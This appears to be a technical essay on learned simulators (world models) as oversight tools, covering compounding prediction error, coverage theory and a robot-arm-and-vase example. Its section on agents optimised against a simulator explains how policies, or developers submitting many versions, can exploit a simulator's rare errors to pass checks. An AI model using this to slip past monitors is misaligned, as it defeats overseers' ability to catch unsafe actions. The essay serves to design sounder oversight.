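# How Much Behavioural Diversity a Learned Simulator Needs Before It Can Support Oversight

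## What a learned simulator does for an overseer

A learned simulator, also called a dynamics model or world model, is a computer model that predicts what happens next when an agent, such as a robot or a software assistant, takes an action. It learns its rules from recordings of agents acting, whereas engineers build a physics simulator from equations. Most work on learned simulators aims for better planning or more efficient training. An overseer, either a person or an automatic monitor, can also use one to see what an agent would do and stop it before it acts in the world.

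*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety of these models, points out that a wrong prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable to an overseer. It also notes that a physics simulator can come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well the patterns in that data carry over to new cases. So it matters a great deal whose behaviour the recordings contain.

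### The basic terms

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) studies safety checks using a task in which a robot arm has to pick up a globe and put it on a shelf without toppling a vase on the way. A physics simulator stands in for the real world.

The state is everything about the scene at one moment that affects what happens next, which here means where the arm, the globe and the vase are and how fast they are moving. Cameras usually show only part of the state, so a simulator that works from images has to use earlier images as well as the current ones. An action is one command to the arm, here a small change in the gripper's position and angle together with an instruction to open or close. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each possible action, in every situation. A rollout is the sequence of steps that results when a policy acts for a while, in the world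 or inside the simulator.

Occupancy is how often a policy visits each combination of state and action. For rollouts of H steps, the occupancy of policy π is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a\mid\pi).$$

Two policies can both put the globe on the shelf every time and still have very different occupancies. For example, one might swing wide of the vase while the other passes a centimetre from it. A simulator trained only on wide swings has no data about what happens that close to the vase.

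### How the simulator learns, and how its errors grow

The training data are triples: a state, the action that the agent took there, and the state that followed. The model f, with adjustable parameters θ, guesses the next state, and training changes θ to make the average squared error small:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert f_\theta(s_i,a_i)-s_{i+1}\rVert^2.$$

Some models output a probability distribution over next states instead, and training raises the probability of the state that actually followed. Either way, the sum includes only triples from the recordings. If no recording shows an arm touching the vase, training does not penalise a model for predicting that the gripper will pass straight through it.

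To look further ahead, the simulator takes its own prediction as the next input, and so on for as many steps as the overseer wants. Errors then feed on errors. Suppose that each single prediction is off by at most ε, and that the real dynamics stretch the gap between two states by at most a factor L per step. The error after h+1 steps is then at most L times the error after h steps, plus ε. Adding this up over H steps gives

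$$e_H\le\varepsilon\,\frac{L^H-1}{L-1}.$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a bound of this kind to Asadi and colleagues, who published it in 2018. With a one-step error of 1 millimetre, the bound reaches about 21 centimetres after 50 steps if L = 1.05, but never exceeds 1 centimetre if L = 0.9. A vase that wobbles and settles back is like the second case, whereas for a vase balanced on its edge, a one-millimetre difference determines whether it falls. The bound holds only if the one-step error stays within ε at the states the simulator itself produces, which can drift away from anything in the recordings.

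Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, tested how prediction errors grow in practice. They built small artificial systems whose stability they could set, trained models on 100 trajectories and tested them on another 100. In stable systems the error soon levelled off. Predictions got much worse as the systems approached instability, and past that point the errors grew too fast to plot. In most of the simulated applications, the error levelled off only when the predictions were already useless for control. Changes to the network's design affected the error less than the system itself did. They also observed that a model's accuracy follows the distribution of its training data, which may not match the intended task.

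Known remedies include keeping rollouts short and training several models and using their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), none of these remedies removes the problem, and tasks with a lot of physical contact are among the worst affected.

### Three uses in oversight

The most modest use of the simulator is to generate clips of behaviour for a person to judge. The person marks which behaviour is acceptable, and a second model learns to make the same judgements. This way, the arm can knock over a hundred vases in simulation without breaking a real one.

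An evaluator can also use the simulator to test a finished policy before deployment. *ProWorld* (2026) describes the usual loop for robots. Each simulated attempt starts from a real camera image, the policy picks an action, the simulator generates what the cameras would show next, and the policy responds. The evaluator counts how many attempts succeed. The survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains that physical trials need hardware and staff, and that a general-purpose robot needs trials in a huge number of settings. In *ProWorld*, the simulated and real success rates of three policies on four tasks had a correlation of 0.95. That is a good result for ranking policies, but it doesn't establish whether a policy is safe, because a simulator that added 20 percentage points to every policy's success rate could have a correlation of 1.

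The simulator can also check each action before the agent takes it. This is useful for agents that operate computers because, as *R-WoM* (2025) notes, many of their actions are irreversible or hard to undo. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies such a check to agents that operate phones. In the vase task, the simulator predicts the state that would follow the arm's proposed movement. A learned score then estimates how far from disaster the arm would stay if it behaved as safely as possible from then on. If the score is above a threshold, the movement goes ahead. Otherwise, a cautious fallback policy takes over. Looking one step ahead seems to avoid compounding error only partly, because Cao and Bansal trained the score on long simulated rollouts. For language agents, *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that the predictions can be unreliable and that even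 reliable ones may not change what the agent does.

### Learning what people want from simulated behaviour

The idea of asking people about imaginary behaviour has a short history. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST. It starts with recordings of random policies, which train the simulator. An optimiser then searches for simulated trajectories worth asking about, and it looks for four sorts:

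- behaviour on which several copies of the reward model (the model of what the person wants) disagree;
- behaviour that the reward model rates very highly, in case the person would not;
- behaviour that it rates very badly, to confirm what counts as unsafe;
- behaviour unlike anything the person has labelled so far.

The person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels. This cycle repeats. Finally, an agent plans its actions using both the simulator and the reward model.

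The experiments used programs that gave the correct labels in place of human users. In a navigation task with a trap, the reward model learned to recognise every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. Agents from two comparison methods, which could only ask about states they had visited, failed 75% of the time. This result provides almost no evidence about learned simulators, because Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics of that task by hand. Their car-racing game provides better evidence, because its simulator learned from random driving, and the method again beat the comparisons. The most useful queries showed the worst behaviour, since the car rarely got into such states without a deliberate search for them.

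Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, tried the same approach with real people and a first-person 3D world, in which an agent collects apples and can fall off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the world, and their recordings trained the simulator. They were told to explore thoroughly and avoid falling, rather than to collect apples well. Another contractor then spent about 10 hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each, high when the agent neared an apple and negative when it neared the edge.

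The agent trained by Rahtz and colleagues ate two of the three apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error. The standard agent ate all three apples but fell more than 900 times during training, even in the best case. With the new method, contractors' mistakes caused all the falls during training. When the researchers discarded every recording that contained a fall and repeated the procedure, the deployed agent was about as safe as before.

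A simulator may still need failures in its data, despite that last result. According to the paper, the agent learned to keep away from the edge without any record of the fall because people could mark the approach as bad. Some dangers have no approach that people could mark. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor is safe one moment and has broken the cup the next. Rahtz and colleagues also say in an appendix that their simulator was not good enough to test the finished agent in, because it did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the environment closely enough. It could therefore support the first use above but not the second.

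The current version of this line of work is DROPJ, from Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. It drops the optimiser:

1. People play a car-racing game for 600 episodes, mostly safely and with some deliberate mistakes, and the recordings train the simulator. A harder version with potholes and other cars took 800 episodes.
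2. A person then plays inside the simulator for about five minutes and drives badly on purpose some of the time.
3. The person compares pairs of short clips from that session and says which is better, and whether either is unsafe. The reward model gives more weight to comparisons about safety.
4. The car drives in the original game, planning with the simulator and the reward model.

Kazantzidis and colleagues measured the return (the game's score), the share of time on the grass, and how much of the person's time the method used. After 500 comparisons, or about 66 minutes of feedback, the car almost never touched the grass. It was significantly safer than cars trained on plain preferences, though it scored less than the best of those. ReQueST's optimiser needed over three minutes to produce each clip, so the person waited about four hours in total for its best model.

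The researchers also retrained the simulator on far fewer episodes. With 25, it could barely reproduce a turn, but the car drove only a little worse. With 10, the car could do little more than drive straight ahead. So a simulator can be good enough for planning even when it predicts the world poorly. Poor predictions also affected the labelling. Out of 600 pairs of clips, two annotators both skipped 172, partly because the simulator had produced scenes that made no sense. Someone teaching a reward model can skip such clips, but a monitor that has to judge an action can't, unless it treats every confusing prediction as an alarm.

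### Why oversight asks more than policy training

In all three studies the researchers built the agent themselves. The apple-collecting agent, for example, chose among 128 random plans, each consisting of some turning and then walking forward. Its designers knew roughly what the simulator would have to predict and could collect suitable data. An overseer gets a policy that someone else made, perhaps a later version of it. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, describes this problem in robot evaluation, where the match between simulated and real success depends on which policies the evaluator tried, and a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that goes to new states.

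In one respect, simulator errors matter more for planning than for evaluating a fixed policy. A planner searches for the action sequence with the best predicted result, so it tends to choose sequences whose results the simulator overestimates. A fixed policy has not been optimised against the simulator's predictions, unless its developer trained it in that same simulator.

The overseer must also predict bad behaviour, and in some detail. To train a policy, it is often enough for the simulator to rank a good plan above a bad one. If the arm's planner has already ruled out everything near the vase, training doesn't require predicting whether the vase would have wobbled or smashed, but oversight does. *WorldFailBench* (2026), a set of tests for robot simulators, includes a case in which the researchers moved a basket that the robot needed. Success in the reference environment collapsed, but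 the learned simulator still predicted high success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) found simulators that overestimated real success on some tasks and underestimated it on others.

These two kinds of error do not cost the same. A false clearance is a case in which the simulator predicts an acceptable outcome and the real outcome is unacceptable. In a false alarm the simulator predicts trouble that would not have come. Cao and Bansal say of their robot that failures are irreversible, while an unfinished task leaves everything intact and the arm can try again. Let p be the chance that a proposed movement breaks the vase. Blocking it is the cheaper choice when

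$$p>\frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}}+C_{\text{clearance}}},$$

where the C's are the costs of the two errors. If a broken vase costs as much as 50 needless stops, the monitor should block anything with more than about a 2% chance of breaking it.

Plain accuracy is therefore a bad way to judge a simulator for this job. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 proposed movements would break the vase, and that each break is as bad as 50 needless stops. A simulator that always shows the vase upright is right 95% of the time, but it misses all 50 breaks, which is as bad as 2,500 needless stops. Another simulator that misses 5 breaks and raises 100 false alarms is right only 89.5% of the time, but its errors are as bad as just 350 needless stops.

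An overseer can reduce false clearances by accepting more false alarms. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) made this trade by weighting training errors by severity, which cut the total cost of missed failures from 1,940 to 313 for its simplest model. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), the user sets the maximum acceptable rate of missed warnings, and lowering it can cause more false alarms. This trade has a limit. One method Cao and Bansal tested treats every unfamiliar state as unsafe. When they disturbed the simulator's timing and inputs, this method had the fewest failures, but it interrupted so often that the arm frequently stalled.

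This kind of caution also depends on a signal of uncertainty, and a simulator can be wrong without producing one. Cao and Bansal trained a simulator on 1,500 drives of a simulated car, then added a slippery patch on which the car went 50% faster. Disagreement among an ensemble of predictors was supposed to flag unfamiliar situations, but the predictors kept agreeing until the car crashed. Including failures in the training data doesn't guarantee good predictions either. The training set for the vase task had 1,286 failed attempts and 1,714 safe ones, yet a standard check built on the resulting simulator intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save.

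Recordings of random driving, careful exploration, and play with deliberate mistakes each produced a simulator good enough for an agent that the simulator's designers had built around it. In coverage theory, the concentrability coefficient measures how far a set of recordings falls short for some other agent, but only once that agent is specified. Which recorded behaviour is enough when the overseer did not choose the agent and the agent contributed none of the recordings?

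## Choosing which agents the simulator must predict

Whether a set of recordings is diverse enough depends on the target agents, the ones whose behaviour the overseer wants the simulator to predict. Recordings of robot arms that swing wide of the vase may be enough for checking other arms that do the same, but not for checking an arm that passes close to it. The overseer should therefore name the target agents before anyone collects data.

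The simulator may have to predict a fixed list of known agents, agents close to known ones, any agent at all, or an agent that somebody has optimised against the simulator itself. Each case is harder than the one before.

### A fixed list of known agents

An overseer with access to every agent can run each one in the real world, train the simulator on the recordings and compare its predictions with what happened. *WoVR+* (2026) compared real and simulated results for two robot policies on three tasks. Each policy attempted each task 120 times on the real robot and 120 times in the simulator. The real and simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.97 across the six pairs of policy and task. Some of that agreement may only reflect differences in task difficulty, since there were just two policies.

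The list of agents goes out of date as soon as a developer trains one of them further. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) found that a simulator fitted to one agent's data can mismatch another agent's rollouts. *WoVR* (2026) deals with this by keeping the simulator aligned with the robot policy as the policy changes. That is practical when one team controls both, but an overseer usually doesn't.

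### Agents close to known ones

An overseer who can't retrain the simulator for every update needs to know how far an agent can change before the predictions become unreliable. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) measured this in *When to Trust Your Model*. They trained a model on recordings of one policy, kept improving the policy without retraining the model, and checked the model's error on each new version of the policy. The error rose as the policy moved further from the original. When they trained the model on more data from the original policy, the error started lower and rose more slowly.

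Extra recordings of today's arm can improve predictions about next month's arm, probably because policies in this kind of training act partly at random, so a larger set of recordings contains more of their unusual actions. If so, extra recordings of an arm that never goes near the vase would help much less. Another limit is that the slower rise was found for small changes in policy.

The paper has a theoretical bound as well. Let η be a policy's real return, which is its total reward when a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its value, and let η̂ be the return that the model predicts. Let ε_m be the model's error on the data-collecting policy, and let ε_π be the policy divergence: the largest gap, in any state, between the probabilities that the new and old policies give to any set of actions. If no reward is larger than r_max, the bound simplifies to

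$$\hat\eta-\eta\ \le\ \frac{2\,r_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\bigl(\gamma\,\epsilon_m+2\,\epsilon_\pi\bigr).$$

The proof counts the change of policy twice, because it first compares the new policy in the world with the old policy in the world, and then compares the old policy in the world with the new policy in the model. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, so that the highest possible return is 10. With a model error of 0.01 and no change of policy, the real return could be 1.8 below the prediction. If the policies differ by one percentage point, the possible shortfall is 5.8, and at two percentage points it is 9.8, which makes the guarantee almost useless.

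Janner and colleagues call the bound overly pessimistic because it doesn't account for the model's ability to generalise beyond its data. They suggest using the measured trend to estimate the error on a new policy as ε_m plus ε_π times the slope. An overseer could measure the same trend with rollouts from a few successive versions of an agent.

It also matters which version of a policy supplies the recordings. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained two models on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus 1,000 rollouts of a robot policy. One model's rollouts came from the finished policy, and the other's came from an earlier saved version whose behaviour was more varied. On test episodes from the whole family of saved versions, the model trained on the earlier version's rollouts had the lower error at every prediction length on both tasks.

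### Actions that the recorded agent rarely takes

A small difference between two policies can matter a great deal if it leads to states that the recordings barely cover. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates this out-of-trajectory problem with an environment of four regions. In the first region, action 1 leads to the second region and then to the fourth, where the agent earns a reward of 1 at every step. Action 2 leads to the third region, where every reward is negative. The recorded policy almost never takes action 2, so the recordings contain almost nothing about the third region.

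Training can't correct the gap, because errors there hardly affect the average. In the example, the model predicts a reward of 20 in the third region instead of the true −1. If that region makes up one in 10,000 recorded steps, the mistake adds only about 0.002 to the average error. Because the model predicts 20, the best policy according to the model always takes action 2. An overseer who used this model to check an agent that took action 2 would wrongly clear the agent.

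Delgrange and colleagues prove that the problem stays under control if the new policy remains in a neighbourhood of the recorded one. They compare the two policies' probabilities for each action in each state. The ratio of new to old must stay between 2 − C and C, where C is below 1/γ, and actions that the old policy never takes stay forbidden. If D is the largest ratio, then

$$|\text{real return}-\text{predicted return}|\ \le\ \bar{T}\cdot\frac{L_R/\gamma+K L_P}{1/D-\gamma}.$$

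Here T̄ is the average episode length under the old policy, L_R and L_P are the model's errors in predicting rewards and next states on the old policy's data, and K is a constant that depends on how smooth the model is. So the overseer can put an upper limit on the error for a new agent using only recordings of the old one. A further theorem guarantees that the real improvement is at least the improvement the model predicts, minus a similar error term.

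The neighbourhood allows only small policy changes. With γ = 0.9, the bound is about twice as loose for D = 1.05 as for an unchanged policy, and 11 times as loose for D = 1.1. With γ = 0.99, an action's probability may rise from 10% to only about 10.1%. Delgrange and colleagues found the limit hard to enforce strictly, so their algorithm discourages larger changes instead of forbidding them. An overseer would also need both policies' action probabilities in every state, which a developer may not share.

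### False cues from regular behaviour

A policy with regular habits creates another difficulty, called policy confounding in *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023). In one of the paper's mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of that colour. The shortest route runs along the top after a green signal and along the bottom after a purple one. Once the agent always takes the shortest route, it can tell the colour from its location and forget the signal.

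Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and then added a patch of ice that made them slip from one route to the other. The agents could no longer choose the right goal. Agents that learned from 100,000 past steps, collected under many earlier policies, still chose correctly, but those that learned from only the latest 10,000 did not. Random actions during training helped in this maze, though random noise was not always enough in another environment. These are toy environments, but *Breaking Habits* (2025) lists several other studies that report the effect.

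The same thing can happen to a simulator. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning*, describe a policy that pushes a ball up or down to keep it near the height 62.5. If the ball is at height y, the push is about

$$a\approx\frac{62.5-y}{15},$$

and the next height is y + a on average. Rearranging the first formula gives y ≈ 62.5 − 15a, so in the recordings the next height is about 62.5 − 14a. A model can fit the data fairly well with that rule, even though it implies that pushing the ball up makes it go down. Ordinary training did produce a model with reversed responses. Its error was small for the policy in the training data and much larger for policies that aimed at distant heights.

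In the vase task, suppose the recorded arm always slows down near the vase and moves fast only on the other side of the table. The vase then wobbles only during slow movements, so a simulator could learn that fast movements are safe. More recordings of the same arm would reinforce this mistake, but a few recordings of fast movements near the vase would correct it.

### Any agent at all

If the overseer wants to predict any possible agent, the simulator has to be right about every action in every state the arm can reach. Each command to the arm has six numbers for position and angle, plus a choice of open or close. With only ten settings for each number, that makes two million possible actions in a single state.

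A simulator might still manage this if it could combine things it has seen separately. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this ability by training models on expert recordings of tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block to a target, and then giving them new tasks in the same environments, such as avoiding the block. The training data included each kind of state and each action, but not in the combinations the new tasks required, because an expert far from the block nearly always moves towards it. Every type of model they tested had trouble with the new combinations. Prediction got worse even for models given exact object positions instead of images, so poor vision can't be the whole explanation.

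Nam and colleagues explain how a model can come to ignore the action altogether. If T is the true dynamics and π the expert's policy, the recordings show

$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\int T(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,da,$$

which is what happens next when the expert chooses the action. Where the expert almost always does the same thing, a model that predicts this average fits the data as well as one that uses the action. For an overseer this is a dangerous failure. A careless arm proposes a movement straight at the vase, and the simulator shows the careful detour that the expert would have made.

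Nam and colleagues consider full coverage unrealistic in many control problems. Chen and colleagues instead train the model to reduce its error on the policy it predicts worst. An overseer can also narrow the set of possible agents. For example, if a robot arm has a mechanical speed limit, the simulator doesn't need to predict high-speed collisions.

### An agent optimised against the simulator

Optimisation makes a simulator's rare errors common. Suppose that a planner compares 1,000 plans that are equally good in reality, and that the simulator's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The planner picks the plan with the highest prediction, which the simulator overestimates by about 3.2σ on average. Similarly, a simulator can be right about 99.99% of movements and still be wrong about every movement of an agent that has learned to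 make only the other 0.01%. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* points out that such failures don't require an attacker.

*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) describes a maze in which an agent reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven by going through a wall that the model failed to learn. Such errors are concentrated where the training data are sparse.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained simulators of a four-legged robot on 200 seconds of walking that contained no falls. Three of these simulators were accurate on recordings held back from training. Policies trained inside them had predicted returns of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, compared with 2.07 for a policy trained in the originally released simulator. When tested in a physics model, those three policies fell in every episode, while the fourth fell in 10%. Inside the learned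 simulators, at most 0.2% of episodes had ended in a fall. The three failed policies had moved 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the training data than the policy the system's original developers released.

Singh's hand-built physics model differs from the source of the recordings, which may explain some of the falls. The difference can't easily explain all of them, because the developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the physics model. In a later experiment, Singh fine-tuned the released simulator on data from the physics model and tested 18 of the copies. All 18 predicted better than the original at one and eight steps ahead, but most policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk.

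*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. The paper proves that when an optimiser can freely make small adjustments to a policy, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The reason is that when the real and predicted returns do not always increase in the same direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The proof covers environments with finitely many states and actions.

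Large reversals are avoidable over short horizons. Let δ be the model's largest error in transition probabilities, over all states and actions, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. No two policies can be in the wrong order by more than ε in both the real and the predicted returns as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

$$H=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

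With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives 11 steps. Cutting δ to 0.001 increases that to only about 33 steps. Because δ is the largest error anywhere, an overseer can't obtain it from average accuracy on a test set.

Some evidence points the other way. Janner and colleagues trained a simulated hopping robot using short predicted rollouts and found that its predicted and real returns were highly correlated. *Dream-MPC* (2026) also found small gaps between predicted and real returns on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, which it attributes to the short horizon and replanning at every step. But whoever builds the agent controls both safeguards. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) concludes that a model may be good enough to rank policies over short horizons and still be unsafe for training them.

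A developer can also optimise against a simulator without training anything in it. For example, submitting 100 versions of an agent and deploying whichever passes the overseer's check is a weak search for the simulator's errors.

### A specification for the vase task

The written specification for the arm and the vase might look like this, with numbers that are only examples. The overseer should count errors separately for each group of agents, because good predictions for weaker agents could otherwise hide bad predictions for careless ones.

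- Prediction: for each movement that the arm proposes, whether the vase will fall within the next two seconds.
- Weaker agents: saved versions from every stage of the current policy's training, including those that drop the globe or stop halfway. The developer can supply them, so this is a fixed list.
- Stronger agents: policies that finish up to twice as fast as the best recorded one. They may pass closer to the vase or take a new route, so the overseer can't assume that they are close to a known agent.
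- Careless agents: policies that move the globe without regard to the vase, and may hit it from any side at any speed up to the arm's mechanical limit. The developer probably has none, so somebody will have to build them or steer the arm by hand.
- Newly updated agents: the next version of the current policy. The simulator may clear its movements only after supervised real rollouts, and only if the prediction error on those is no higher than on earlier versions.
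- Not covered: any agent that someone has trained in this simulator, or chosen because it passed the simulator's checks. The simulator may block such an agent's movements but may not clear them.

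## Calculating how well a data mix covers an agent

The specification for the vase task names the target agents, but the recordings come from other agents. We can calculate how much this matters using coverage theory, a part of reinforcement learning theory. It gives an upper bound on the simulator's prediction error for a target agent, based on the simulator's average error on the recordings and a ratio that compares the agent's behaviour with the recorded behaviour.

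The quantity to predict is the agent's return, which is its total discounted reward. The reward can be any score the overseer cares about, such as 1 for each step the vase is upright and 0 for each step after it falls.

### From one-step errors to an error in the return

Let P(s′|s,a) be the real probability that state s′ follows when an agent takes action a in state s, and let P̂ be the simulator's probability. The L1 error adds up the differences over all possible next states:

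$$e(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\bigl|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\bigr|.$$

If the vase has a 5% chance of falling and the simulator predicts 3%, the L1 error is 0.04, because the simulator is off by 0.02 on "falls" and by 0.02 on "stays up". The largest possible L1 error is 2.

Now imagine a rollout that runs in the world for t steps and then continues in the simulator. With t = 0, its expected return is the simulator's prediction η̂. As t grows, it approaches the real return η. Moving the switch one step later changes the source of just one next state, and two facts limit the effect on the return:

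- An L1 error of e means that the simulator has put a probability of e/2 on the wrong next states.
- If rewards lie in a range of width R, the predicted return from one next state can exceed the predicted return from another by at most R/(1 − γ).

The change is therefore at most γ^(t+1) · (e/2) · R/(1 − γ), averaged over the states and actions that the agent reaches in the world at step t. Adding up the changes for every t gives

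$$|\hat\eta-\eta|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\bigl[e(s,a)\bigr].$$

The occupancy d^π is now the discounted version, in which early steps count for more. Step t has a weight of (1 − γ)γ^t, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. The occupancy of a state-action pair is the chance that the agent visits it at each step, multiplied by that step's weight and added up over all steps.

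With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, returns range from 0 to 10, and the average error is multiplied by 45.

The bound is related to the simulation lemma, but the lemma uses the largest L1 error in any state instead of the average. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain that the usual proof of the lemma lets the simulator misplace more probability at every step, until the total exceeds 1. If the largest error is 0.3, the lemma allows the prediction to be off by 13.5, which is impossible on a scale of 10. Their corrected formula gives 5.7. For an error of 0.001, both give about 0.045.

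The version with the average error can be exact. Suppose the simulator always shows the vase upright, but the real vase has a 5% chance of falling at each step and stays down once it falls. With a reward of 1 for every upright step, the predicted return is 10 and the real one is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 6.9. The L1 error is 0.1 while the vase stands and zero afterwards, which averages to 0.069 over the real occupancy. Multiplying by 45 gives 3.1, exactly the gap between the predicted and real returns. Lobel and Parr use the same example to prove that their own formula is tight, but the world and the simulator are swapped here to produce a false clearance.

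An overseer may care less about a return than about the chance of a single accident. Let p be the real chance that the vase falls within H steps and p̂ the predicted chance. Whatever the next state is, the chance of a later fall lies between 0 and 1, so the same argument gives

$$|\hat p-p|\ \le\ \frac{H}{2}\times\text{average L1 error},$$

where the average uses the undiscounted occupancy over H steps. Over 50 steps, an average error of 0.001 could shift the predicted chance by 2.5 percentage points.

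For smooth motion, L1 error can penalise a tiny miss as heavily as a large one. If a simulator predicts one exact position for the globe and misses by a millimetre, its L1 error is 2, the same as if it had put the globe on the ceiling. The L1 bound is more useful for simulators that predict probabilities of coarse outcomes, such as whether the vase falls. For exact positions, the earlier bound with the stretching factor L is more suitable.

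### From the agent's steps to the recorded steps

The overseer can't measure the average error on the target agent's own steps, because the agent contributed no recordings. Let μ(s,a) be the share of recorded steps that have state s and action a. If the agent never visits a pair more than C times as often as the recordings contain it, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e]=\sum_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\,\mu(s,a)\,e(s,a)\ \le\ C\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e].$$

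The smallest C that works is the concentrability coefficient, which Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, define for a single policy as

$$C^\pi=\max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Writing ε for the average L1 error on the recordings, the whole bound is

$$|\hat\eta-\eta|\ \le\ \frac{\gamma R}{2(1-\gamma)^2}\,C^\pi\varepsilon.$$

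With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.045C on the scale from 0 to 10. C is at least 1, since both distributions add up to 1. When C is above about 222, the bound exceeds the maximum of 10 and is no use to the overseer. If the agent does something that the recordings don't contain, C is infinite. Ross and Bagnell published a guarantee based on this ratio in 2012. The overseer should measure ε on recordings kept out of training, because a model can have a very small error on training data it has memorised.

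The error in the estimated chance of an accident within 50 steps is at most 0.025C. The monitor described earlier blocks any movement with more than about a 2% chance of breaking the vase. Guaranteeing that its estimate is within one percentage point for an agent with C = 2 would require an average error of no more than 0.0002.

### An example with three regions

Suppose the overseer sorts every combination of state and action in the vase task into one of three regions: on the task path, near misses with the vase, and far off the path. The numbers below are invented. The first three rows show how often each kind of recorded agent is in each region, and the last three show the same for the target agents.

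| Agent | On the task path | Near misses | Far off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert (recorded) | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Intermediate (recorded) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Random (recorded) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| New expert (target) | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Weak agent (target) | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Reckless agent (target) | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

With recordings of experts only, the reckless agent is far off the path 30 times as often as the recordings are (0.30 against 0.01). It has near misses 6.7 times as often. The largest ratio counts, so C is 30. Other mixes of data give these coefficients:

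| Recordings | New expert | Weak agent | Reckless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 2.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Intermediate only | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Random only | 16.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 |
| Equal thirds | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 8% expert, 78% intermediate, 14% random | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

If the average error on the recordings is 0.001 in each case, a simulator trained on experts could be off by up to 0.09 for the new expert and 1.35 for the reckless agent. With the last mix, the limit is about 0.08 for both.

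The figure of 1.35 is for the worst possible distribution of errors. An overseer can get a lower figure by measuring the error separately in each region. Suppose that on expert recordings the average errors are 0.0002 on the path, 0.004 in near misses and 0.046 far off, which still gives an overall average of 0.001. Weighting them by the reckless agent's occupancy gives 0.016, so the prediction could be off by 0.73 instead of 1.35. However, the far-off average comes from only 1% of the recordings.

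Using only three regions also implicitly assumes that, within each region, the simulator is about as accurate on the target's steps as on the recorded ones. Suppose that 90% of the reckless agent's near misses are fast, but only 10% of the recorded ones are. With the last mix in the table, the ratio is 1.7 for near misses overall but about 15 for fast ones. Splitting a region can raise C but never lower it.

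C depends on the composition of the data, not its size. Adding 970,000 steps from experts to 30,000 recorded steps split in equal thirds provides more examples of everything, including 13 times as many near misses, but it raises C for the reckless agent from 2.4 to about 17. The average error is now taken mostly over easy steps, and it would have to fall to a seventh of its old value to keep the bound the same. An overseer comparing two data sets should therefore compare the product of C and ε.

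### The best mix for a set of agents

Each number in the table of coefficients is a single-policy concentrability coefficient. The largest number in a row is the all-policy coefficient, which covers every target at once. It is 30 for expert data and 2.4 for equal thirds. *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2022) defines the coverability coefficient as the lowest all-policy coefficient that any data distribution can achieve.

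They proved that the lowest achievable coefficient equals the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the highest occupancy that any target has there. To achieve a coefficient of C, the data must give each pair at least 1/C of its highest target occupancy. The data's shares add up to 1, so C can't be less than the sum of those highest occupancies, and data in exactly those proportions achieves that minimum. (Their definition treats each step of an episode separately and uses the worst step.) In the example, the highest occupancies are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, which add up to 1.7.

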